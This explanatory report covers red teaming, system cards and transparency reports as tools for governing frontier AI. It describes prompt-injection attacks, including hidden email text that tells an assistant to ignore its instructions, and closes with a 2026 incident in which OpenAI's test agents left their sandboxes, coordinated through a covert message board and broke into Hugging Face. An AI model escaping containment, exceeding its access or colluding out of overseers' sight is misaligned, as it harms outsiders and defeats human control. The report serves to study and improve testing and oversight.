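# Red-team testing and published transparency reports as governance tools for frontier AI models

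## What red teaming and transparency reports are

Red teaming is adversarial testing. People or programs try to make an AI model, or a product built around one, cause harm, break its rules or show a dangerous ability, so that the developer can find weaknesses before someone exploits them. A transparency report is a published account of a model and its developer's risk assessment, including red-team findings and the developer's response. Governments and AI companies use the two together to govern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Definitions of "frontier" vary. California law sets a fixed threshold, applying the term to foundation models (large models that can serve as the base for many products) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, instead includes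 any general-purpose system whose performance is at most a year behind the state of the art, a threshold that moves as the field advances.

### Red teaming and its neighbours

"Evaluation" can mean almost any systematic assessment of an AI system, and the industry uses its shorthand, "evals", even more loosely. According to the glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), developers who say "evals" mostly mean benchmarks, but some include red teaming and studies of human users. These methods answer different questions, and a good result on one is weak support for a claim about another. Suppose a company is about to release a chat assistant and worries that it might help someone make a toxic gas from household cleaning products.

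A benchmark would give this assistant and its predecessors the same 500 written questions about household chemicals, and a program would grade the answers. Because the questions stay fixed, anyone who has them can rerun the test and compare models. But the questions can leak into a model's training data, and the score becomes a poorer measure of the underlying ability once developers optimize for it.

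A capability evaluation tests what the model can do at its best, whether or not it would normally refuse. For example, the testers would give a search engine to a version of the assistant without its refusals and see whether it can work out a correct procedure. Elicitation is the effort they spend, through tools, prompting or further training, to bring out the model's full ability. If they make little effort, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. A related kind of study measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. The company might give half of a group of volunteers the assistant and the other half only a web browser, then compare their work on a harmless stand-in for the real task. *Principles and Guidelines* also records OpenAI using "uplift" to mean gains from one model version to the next.

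A red team would usually attack the version of the assistant that customers will use. One tester poses as a worried parent, another as a novelist, and a third spreads the request over ten innocent-looking messages. When a tactic fails, they try something else, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. They are testing the safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use: refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring and account controls. If 11 of 200 attempts produce the recipe, the attack success rate is 5.5 per cent, but that figure is meaningful only with a stated way of counting attempts and judging success. Because red teaming looks for the worst case, the rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would run into the recipe.

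An audit examines the company as well as the model. For example, if a company says it retests its chemical filter before every release, an auditor asks for the logs, interviews the staff who ran the tests and checks the dates. Brundage and colleagues call confirming a specific claim "verification" and measuring the properties of a system or organisation "evaluation". The audits they propose do both, with access to non-public information. A third-party evaluator is an auditor or tester from outside the developer, whether a government institute, a non-profit or a contractor.

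A bug bounty pays anyone who reports a flaw, with the amount depending on how serious the flaw is. For example, a customer might report that rhyming a request gets the assistant to provide a recipe it would normally refuse to give. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a study of how developers could back their claims with evidence, recommended that AI companies adopt bug bounties from information security, where they give people a legal alternative to publishing or selling a flaw.

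In practice, red teaming overlaps with other ways of evaluating and overseeing models. Programs now generate attacks in bulk, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that this automation blurs the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking. When a developer reruns a set of old attacks against each new model, the exercise is hard to distinguish from a benchmark. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), an interview study of 17 practitioners in China, describes a similar blurring with algorithm auditing and content moderation. So when a company writes "we red-teamed the model", readers learn little unless it also says who attacked what, and how.

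### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces represented Prussian forces and red pieces the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US military set up permanent red teams and taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans.

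Red teaming entered computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators imitate attackers against classified systems to find weaknesses that could then be fixed. Later groups, some called "tiger teams", did similar work for other organisations. A modern security red team may also test the locks on a building or persuade an employee to reveal a password, because its target is the whole organisation.

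The definitions of red teaming lost much of that breadth in the move to AI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* describes red teams as looking for flaws in "a plan, organization, or technical system", and OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* repeated that wording in 2023. That year's US executive order on AI, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), kept most of the phrase but limited the target to "an AI system". Majumdar and colleagues regard this as a loss. They argue that AI red teams now look for flaws in finished models and neglect the surrounding software, the people who use it and the earlier question of whether anyone should build the system at all.

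*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of the narrower practice. The researchers recruited 324 US crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic and collected 38,961 attacks. In each attack, a worker held an open-ended conversation with an assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end the worker rated the attack from 0 to 4. The researchers let the workers decide what counted as harmful. They also used the workers' choices to train a model that scores replies for harmlessness, and used those scores to build safer assistants.

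Anthropic compared four types of assistant at three sizes. Assistants trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for replies people prefer, became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. In the team's earlier work on fixed tests, showing a model examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation had looked like an effective safety measure, but it made no significant difference against live attackers. The data are limited because about 50 of the workers produced some 80 per cent of the attacks. Anthropic released the dataset and described its methods in detail so that others could work towards common standards.

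Crowdworkers generally lack the expertise to judge advice on subjects such as nuclear materials. OpenAI used outside testers for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and for GPT-4 it engaged more than 50 experts in fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, law and education. These experts tested early versions of the model and then versions with new safeguards, over several rounds. The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI acknowledged that its testers came mostly from English-speaking Western countries and from academic or industry backgrounds, and that the exercise did not cover every risk. It also said that it used the term "red team" loosely and was looking for clearer terms, partly to avoid giving false assurance.

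### Model cards, system cards and the rest

Transparency reports have a different origin from red teaming. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. The paper addressed models that make more errors for some groups than for others. Commercial face recognition, for example, had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and such faults tended to surface only once a product was in use. A model card would state the intended uses and the uses to avoid, and break down results by groups such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of them. The proposal had nine headings and two worked examples, a smile detector and a toxic comment detector. It did not require developers to reveal proprietary techniques, and it recognised that they might be unable to describe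 their training data. The format spread widely, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards.

A system card describes a whole AI product, including the parts around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to the engine of a vehicle and credits Meta with formalising the system card to cover the other parts. Meta's own cards explain to general readers how Facebook and Instagram rank what they show. OpenAI adopted the name for GPT-4 and described its use policies, access controls and monitoring along with the model. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Readers could not tell from a card about the model alone which of the two is riskier to release.

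"System card" now usually means the document a developer publishes with a frontier model to describe its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Google calls its version a model card. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for how it assesses severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. Regulation has shaped the form of two other documents, the transparency report as narrowly defined in California law and the Model Report under the EU Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI developers can sign.

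| Document | Author | Main audience | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card, as first proposed | Whoever releases the model | Users, other developers, policymakers, people whom the model affects | With the model's release |
| System card | Frontier developer | The public, above all researchers, customers and policymakers | Usually with the release; updates may follow |
| Safety framework | Frontier developer | Its own decision-makers, and outsiders who want to hold it to its rules | Ahead of the release decision; covers many models |
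| Transparency report (California) | Frontier developer | The public and the state | At or before deployment |
| Model Report (EU Code) | Developer that has signed the Code | The EU AI Office; it need not be public | Around the model's release in the EU |

One release can involve several of these documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives results for the risks singled out in the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It relies on a separate Risk Report from the month before for the risk that the model might act against its developers' intentions. A reader needs all three documents to find out whether Anthropic followed its own rules.

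Model cards have grown much longer than Mitchell's two pages. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) put the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided not to make generally available, at 244 pages. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google instead published a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety and security report, by thezvi's count in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Much of the added length comes from a wider range of tests. The Opus 5.5 card covers, among other things, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, election integrity and how the model behaves when it operates a computer by itself.

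Developers sometimes correct a system card after publishing it, and some cards rely on earlier ones for details. A day after publication, the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview listed corrections to an outside evaluator's findings and the removal of a quotation that had come from a different model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) introduced GPT-5.2 and referred readers to earlier cards for safeguards that had largely stayed the same.

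### Why testing and reporting go together

Anyone can attack a public chatbot, but outsiders cannot repeat many of the tests that matter most for severe risk, because developers run them on versions that customers never get. OpenAI often used an early version of GPT-4 with minimal safeguards to describe the model's risks. Anthropic used a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to measure how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign. The developer may also be the only one who knows how many attempts the testers made and which results it left out. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information seldom settles such questions, including whether a company softened or withheld bad news.

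Other people see this evidence mainly through reports. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, write that these documents give researchers and policymakers a chance to inspect what lies behind a release, but are frustrating because companies test different things and, even when they report the same benchmark, may have used different versions or settings. The reports also depend on the tests, since without them a card would contain little except description and promises.

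The difficulty is that the company with the most to lose from a bad result also writes the account of it. Ren and colleagues point to the reputational risk of disclosure. Some secrecy is reasonable too, as a full description of how a chemical-weapons filter failed would help the next attacker. For Brundage and colleagues it follows that publication alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, and that independent auditors must see what the public cannot. Even with auditors, most of the evidence starts inside the company and reaches a regulator by a chain of this kind:

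1. The developer decides which risks to test, who will test them and how much access they get.
2. Testers attack the model or measure its abilities, and record what they did.
3. The developer and its evaluators work out what the results show about the risk.
4. Managers set that judgement against the safety framework, add safeguards if they see the need, and decide whether to release the model.
5. The developer publishes a system card or transparency report, and may owe regulators a fuller document in private.
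6. Researchers, journalists and third-party evaluators read the report and check what they can.
7. Regulators compare the developer's statements with its framework and with the law, and can demand more information or seek penalties where the law allows.

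## Deciding what to test, who tests and with what access

A red team finds little outside its assignment. If the plan covers only typed questions, for example, nobody will try hiding an instruction in a web page that the model reads. The developer makes most of the decisions about what to test, who tests and with what access before testing begins, and two companies have described how they do it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, dated November 2024, covers campaigns with outside experts since 2022. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe Microsoft's in-house AI red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. The models in both papers are now old, so the test results are out of date, but developers still face the same choices.

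### The harm and the actor

A threat model describes who might cause which harm, and how. OpenAI summarises it as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Its staff choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early test results and know which abilities to expect. Outside testers then expand or refine the list. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading pictures and bias.

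Microsoft's threat models have five parts: the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. For example, a scammer (the actor) might send a message containing hidden text to someone who uses an AI assistant (the system) to summarise their email. The text tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and show a malicious link. This technique, cross-prompt injection, exploits language models' difficulty in distinguishing their operator's instructions from the text they are processing. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise planners to start from the impact and work backwards, because a team that starts from a favourite attack is less likely to find a risk that matters in the real world. They also leave out attacks that require capabilities the model lacks. For example, a small model that cannot decode base64,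 a way of encoding text, does not need to be tested with base64 instructions.

A test plan that covers only attackers would miss cases where a user with no bad intent gets harmful output. Microsoft's testers have posed as people in distress. They also asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses, 50 times per prompt, to see whether it showed men or women. They think harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when an attacker extracts it.

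Planners also have to decide how tightly to define the harm. With a loose brief, testers may all concentrate on the harms that are easiest to produce. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers, and found that testers with little time kept returning to areas where harmful output came easily. A tight brief can leave out harms. One practitioner whom Ren and colleagues interviewed in China had to check whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four to five thousand sensitive terms, a task that would not reveal harms missing from the list.

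Researchers' choice of harms can also be lopsided. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private data. They thought this balance was wrong, partly because efforts to suppress disputed content had made some models refuse harmless requests.

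### The thing tested

A developer can give testers the bare model, a model with some or all of its safeguards, or the finished product. By having the bare model tested early, the developer can learn about its basic abilities while there is still time to act. But *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* warns that a model without post-training, the later stage that makes it follow instructions well, is awkward to use and may not show everything the finished version can do. Testers can attack refusals and filters once the developer has added them, though a pre-release version may still lack the account monitoring that will operate after launch. Only the released product has everything in place, but by then customers are also using it.

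Testing the model alone also misses faults in the software around it. Microsoft's team found that a video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, which let an attacker upload a crafted file and possibly reach internal systems. Prompting the model would not have revealed this flaw. But if testers use only the finished product and a filter blocks an answer, they can't tell whether the model could have given a correct one. A developer worried about severe misuse therefore has reason to test both the model and the product.

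### The testers and their pay

A company's own staff can start testing early and avoid the legal and confidentiality problems of bringing in outsiders, but they are judging their employer's product. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, objected in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Feffer and colleagues add that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it usually have no power to enforce that recommendation.

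The interviews by Ren and colleagues show how such pressure can work. The 17 participants included company staff, contractors and university researchers. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced a "blue team" of 17 senior engineers, who defended the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. The researchers identified three patterns that weaken the work:

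- resistance, when managers treat findings as a threat to the launch;
- inertia, when testers know the developers' methods so well that they attack along predictable lines;
- "mediocracy", when a company aims only for the minimum that regulators will accept.

An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company would avoid being the least compliant firm but aim to be the second least. The sample is small, young and from one country, and some participants recruited others, so it cannot show how common these patterns are at frontier developers elsewhere.

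Outside experts are hard to replace when judging an answer takes specialist knowledge. Microsoft found that a language model could grade answers on simple matters such as hate speech but was less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. The team called in specialists for those subjects. The developer usually picks the experts, and its choice can leave blind spots. Early access to a model may also give the experts an advantage in their own research or business.

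Crowdsourced testers are more varied, but they usually have less time and expertise. Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that gave a crowd both generous resources and open-ended instructions. They thought such an exercise might find more kinds of risk if experts helped judge the results. A government institute has no product to sell, but it depends on the developer for access before a model is released.

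Automated systems let testers work at scale. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes tests that use repeatable methods and score each item without direct human judgement, often by having another language model mark the answers. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT generates variations on a prompt, runs known attacks and scores the replies. It can repeat an attack many times, so testers can estimate how often the attack works. People still have to decide what counts as a new kind of harm. Eleven of the practitioners in China had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which some called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

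Pay affects testers' independence, because a contractor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the client. Developers disclose little about pay. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, developers usually published what they paid crowdworkers but not what they paid experts, and none disclosed the total cost, so outsiders could not work out what a comparable test would cost. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, because philanthropic money is unpredictable and too scarce. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, start the fund. The fund would make testers less dependent on any one company, though the money would still come from the industry being tested.

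The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outsiders can confirm safety claims, bring independent methods and add expertise. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends such assessments "where appropriate", which leaves much to the developer's judgment.

### Access

With black-box access, testers can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's internals. Brundage and colleagues describe most current third-party evaluations as black-box. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or permission to train the model further without filters. White-box access exposes all the internals, including gradients, which show how small changes to an input or to the model would alter the result.

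*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works for any type of model, shows how the system would behave in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need deeper access. The two claims are compatible, since the minimum for an informative audit may not be enough for a rigorous one, and the right level of access depends on what the testers want to know.

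Testers who want to know whether a customer can get past the safeguards should have a customer's access. Microsoft's team found that simple, handwritten attacks often worked at least as well as gradient-based ones, and most commercial systems don't expose their gradients. When a model's weights (its trained parameters) are public, attackers have white-box access, so testers need it too.

Testers with only a customer's access can underestimate what a model can do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that safeguards can hide the upper limit of a model's ability, and that caps on queries may leave testers with too few results for statistical conclusions. Testers can learn more if they see the model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, which can help them distinguish a model that does not know the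 answer from one that is refusing or underperforming. But each extra tester with deep access might leak a dangerous answer or a working attack, so the developer needs strict rules on who sees what.

### Time

Two of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied reportedly involved six to seven months of red teaming before release. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and participants at live events could complete only one task. Short sessions favour harms that are quick to produce. Long campaigns allow harder attacks, but the model may change during testing, so that early findings no longer apply.

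When testing starts matters as much as how long it lasts. Eleven participants in the study by Ren and colleagues described testing that began after the software was built, and four described testing just before release, when a serious finding means expensive rework. One participant said his boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the red team should let the defenders win. Another team got into the back end of a weather-prediction system and generated false disaster reports. Its leaders at first thought the reports might make good promotional material, then angrily ordered the attacks to stop.

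Microsoft schedules repairs as part of red-teaming. For its Phi-3 language models, it alternated rounds of attack and repair, since a fix can fail or introduce a new weakness. A plan that ends on the last day of testing leaves no time to fix the model and test it again.

### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues argue that the term "red teaming" is too loose to support policy because there are so many ways to run an exercise. The 2023 US executive order on AI used the term eight times, but its definition did not specify which risks to look for, who should take part, what resources they need or how to report and manage the results. The six exercises they examined, which included tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and several models at the DEF CON hacker conference, differed in their goals, testers and disclosure. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold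 the model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as the answer to every possible risk verges on "security theater", a display that reassures people without doing much to protect them.

The researchers relied on public documents and acknowledge that companies may do more in private. They also report that in every case red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their finding about releases predates Anthropic's decision not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. To improve red teaming, they propose a bank of questions to ask before, during and after an exercise, such as which version is being tested, how much risk is acceptable and who must make the fixes.

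Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming has become too narrow. They want red teams to work on a system through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. During maintenance, for example, a team would check whether anyone would notice a slow decline in performance, and at retirement it would ask what happens to the stored data. They admit that this would require organisational change and new tools, and that methods from computer security may not carry over to systems that behave probabilistically.

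Bullwinkel and colleagues, writing as practitioners, acknowledge the scepticism, citing Feffer's paper, and respond with examples of attacks on whole systems. In one operation, testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover a product's internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the model write a script to run those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. Such examples answer much of the complaint that red-teaming is too narrow, at least once a product exists, but less of the complaint that it is too loose. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and leaves the fixes to product teams, and the paper gives no rule for when a finding should stop a release. It lists common standards for methods and findings as an open question. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* acknowledges a similar gap and calls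 for "externally specified thresholds" and accountability for the risks that testers discover.

### A sample test plan

The plan below is for a hypothetical model that answers advanced biology questions and browses the web. The developer will keep the weights private and wants to sell access through a chat product in 12 weeks. The figures are illustrative.

| Choice | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
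| Harms | Practical help with making a dangerous pathogen; theft of a user's private data through a malicious web page | Both follow from the model's main abilities. The pathogen could kill many people, and the theft could affect any customer. |
| Actors | A biology graduate working alone with a paid account; a scammer who controls a web page | The graduate can use good advice and has gaps the model might fill. The scammer needs only a visitor. |
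| Thing tested | Weeks 1–4: the near-final model with browsing on and safeguards off. Weeks 5–8: the complete product | The unprotected model shows ability, and the product shows whether the safeguards contain it. Browsing may supply facts the model lacks. |
| Testers | Six outside biologists, three staff security engineers and an automated attacker; a government institute may repeat the biology tests | Biologists can judge whether advice would work. The engineers know injection attacks, and the program can vary and repeat them. The institute checks the developer's choice of experts. |
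| Access | Biologists see the model's reasoning and have no query limit in weeks 1–4, then use customer accounts. Engineers use customer accounts and their own web pages. Nobody receives the weights | Measuring ability takes more than customer access. Testing the safeguards calls for the access a real attacker would have. |
| Time | Eight weeks of testing, two of repairs and two of repeat attacks | A repair may fail or create another weakness. |
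| Pay | 30 days for each biologist at 1,000 dollars a day, whatever the findings | The developer can publish the total of 180,000 dollars, and nobody earns more for a reassuring answer. |
| Failure | Two biologists independently judge that the product removed a serious obstacle for the graduate, or a web page extracts private data | Managers agree the standard before week 1, so they cannot move it after seeing the results. |
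| Left out | Chemical weapons, election misuse, state laboratories, languages other than English | The team lacks the people to test them, and the published account must list them as untested. |

The choice of the graduate is the most debatable entry. A beginner might gain more from the model but fail at the laboratory work, while a state laboratory already employs people who know most of what they could learn from the model. If the developer were mainly worried about beginners, it would need an uplift study with inexperienced volunteers, because testing by six biologists could not replace one.

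The biologists would work on harmless stand-ins for the real task and record each exchange with a severity rating and the reasons for it. Only a few named people would see the full records. Each biologist would spend 20 days on the unprotected model, seven on the product and three on repeat tests. The repeat tests matter if the developer retrains the model after week 4, because the earlier results on its abilities would then apply to a version no customer will use.

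## Running the tests and containing them

Testers can carry out a developer's plan in several ways. People can attack the model by hand, alone or in large public competitions, and programs can generate attacks in bulk. Researchers can measure what volunteers achieve with the model's help, or set the model to work by itself in a simulated network. For years the main danger in this work was a misleading result. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Running a test now includes keeping it from harming outsiders.

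### Attacks by people

In open-ended probing, a tester reads each reply before deciding what to try next. Anthropic's crowdworkers used this method in 2022, and Ganguli and colleagues found harms in the workers' records that nobody had listed in advance, from offensive language to subtler unethical replies that involved no violence. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, visitors attacked chatbots in short sessions. Both exercises are now mainly of historical interest, because the largest model in Anthropic's study had 52 billion parameters and the assistants could only produce text.

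Newer competitions focus on agents, models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosts them on a public website and pays prizes. In the challenge described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), one participant got an assistant to look up and disclose another patient's medical records. The organisers added the attacks to benchmarks and public leaderboards.

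Frontier developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sponsored a later competition on the same site. The competition tested models against indirect prompt injection, the hidden-text attack that Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), participants had two weeks to make 13 models carry out 37 forbidden behaviours. The organisers replaced the models' names with random labels that differed for each participant, so that people would not all pick the same famous target. After removing duplicates, they counted 464 participants, 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successful attacks.

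The successes made up 12.8 per cent of submissions but only 3.2 per cent of chats. The organisers switched off reasoning in most models to make the comparison fairer. Customers often use models with reasoning on, so the rates may not apply to them.

The results of a single competition go out of date when the next model appears. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the prompt-injection contest in early 2026 and then in April, June, July and August. Reflection also co-sponsored a three-week bounty for attacks on agents running within the surrounding software, as customers use them.

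### Attacks by programs

Tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT write prompts and score the replies. An automated attack can use those scores to keep the most successful prompts, vary them and try again. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) describes how a team that doesn't yet know what failure looks like can explore what the model tends to produce, then establish a way to recognise harmful output, before using generated prompts to exploit the model's weaknesses.

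A program can make many more attempts than a human tester. Suppose an attack works once in 200 tries on average. A tester who makes ten attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing it work, while a program that makes 1,000 has a chance of more than 99 per cent. Rare failures matter because a real attacker can use a script to do the same.

The scorer is the weak point. If it marks confident but useless answers as dangerous, the program will collect useless answers. If it marks harmful answers as safe because the harm is expressed in an unfamiliar way, the program will abandon its best attacks. Testers therefore need to read a sample of the replies marked harmful and of those marked safe, and to check that the program hasn't just produced many versions of the same attack.

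### Trials with volunteers

None of these attacks shows whether a dangerous answer would help anyone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in the laboratory in the largest public trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave each of them four hours of training in using language models. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the web. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to choose their own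 materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

Four people in the group with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the group without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. On one core task, growing living cells, 68.8 per cent of the first group succeeded and 55.3 per cent of the second, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models also finished that task about six days sooner, and a larger share of it got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that the group with models succeeded on a typical task at 1.4 times the rate of the group without, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

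The records suggest why the models didn't help more. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and beginners couldn't easily spot the errors. Two-fifths of the group with models never uploaded an image to one. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

This result settles little about the models of late 2026. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models in the trial are also dated, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate worst-case risk or what people could do with better tools built around a model.

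On the other hand, a real attempt would be harder than the trial, because the laboratory was already equipped and participants did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. The trial's lasting contribution is the comparison with written tests. AISI reports that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, writing protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. But in the summer of 2025, using models that did well on written tests did not make beginners competent virologists. Another trial would be needed to find out whether it does now, and because such a trial takes eight weeks and a laboratory, its results will always lag behind the newest models.

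### Agents in simulated networks

In an agent test, the testers give a model tools and a goal, then measure how far it gets without human help. In cybersecurity, the simplest form is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model had a 73 per cent success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

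Each exercise tests a single skill, but a real attack combines many. AISI therefore built a cyber range, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. The testers give the model access to the network, tell it to attack and allow it 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They repeat the run ten times.

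In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. The newer version also solved a second range that the earlier one had failed, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the April result on the first range, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

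Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better. But the range had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active defenders, partly because the best models will soon do too well on an undefended range for it to distinguish between them.

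### The break-in at Hugging Face

Capability evaluations often test models without the filters and monitoring that customers' versions have, so the test environment is the main barrier between the model and the outside world. Developers use a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where the model can run programs without affecting anything outside it.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents had no direct internet access, but their sandboxes could all fetch software from a shared package store.

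In its technical report, OpenAI traces the incident back to training runs in May. An agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package store asking others to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By May 26 agents had also used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access.

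On June 27 a security tool warned of suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic overwhelmed the store, and this time investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

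Agents regained internet access the next day and soon had a new message board. They found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had accidentally exposed online. From July 11 to 13, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of its production machines, gain administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, another internal alarm started the investigation that connected the attack to OpenAI's agents.

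METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows the scale more clearly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group.

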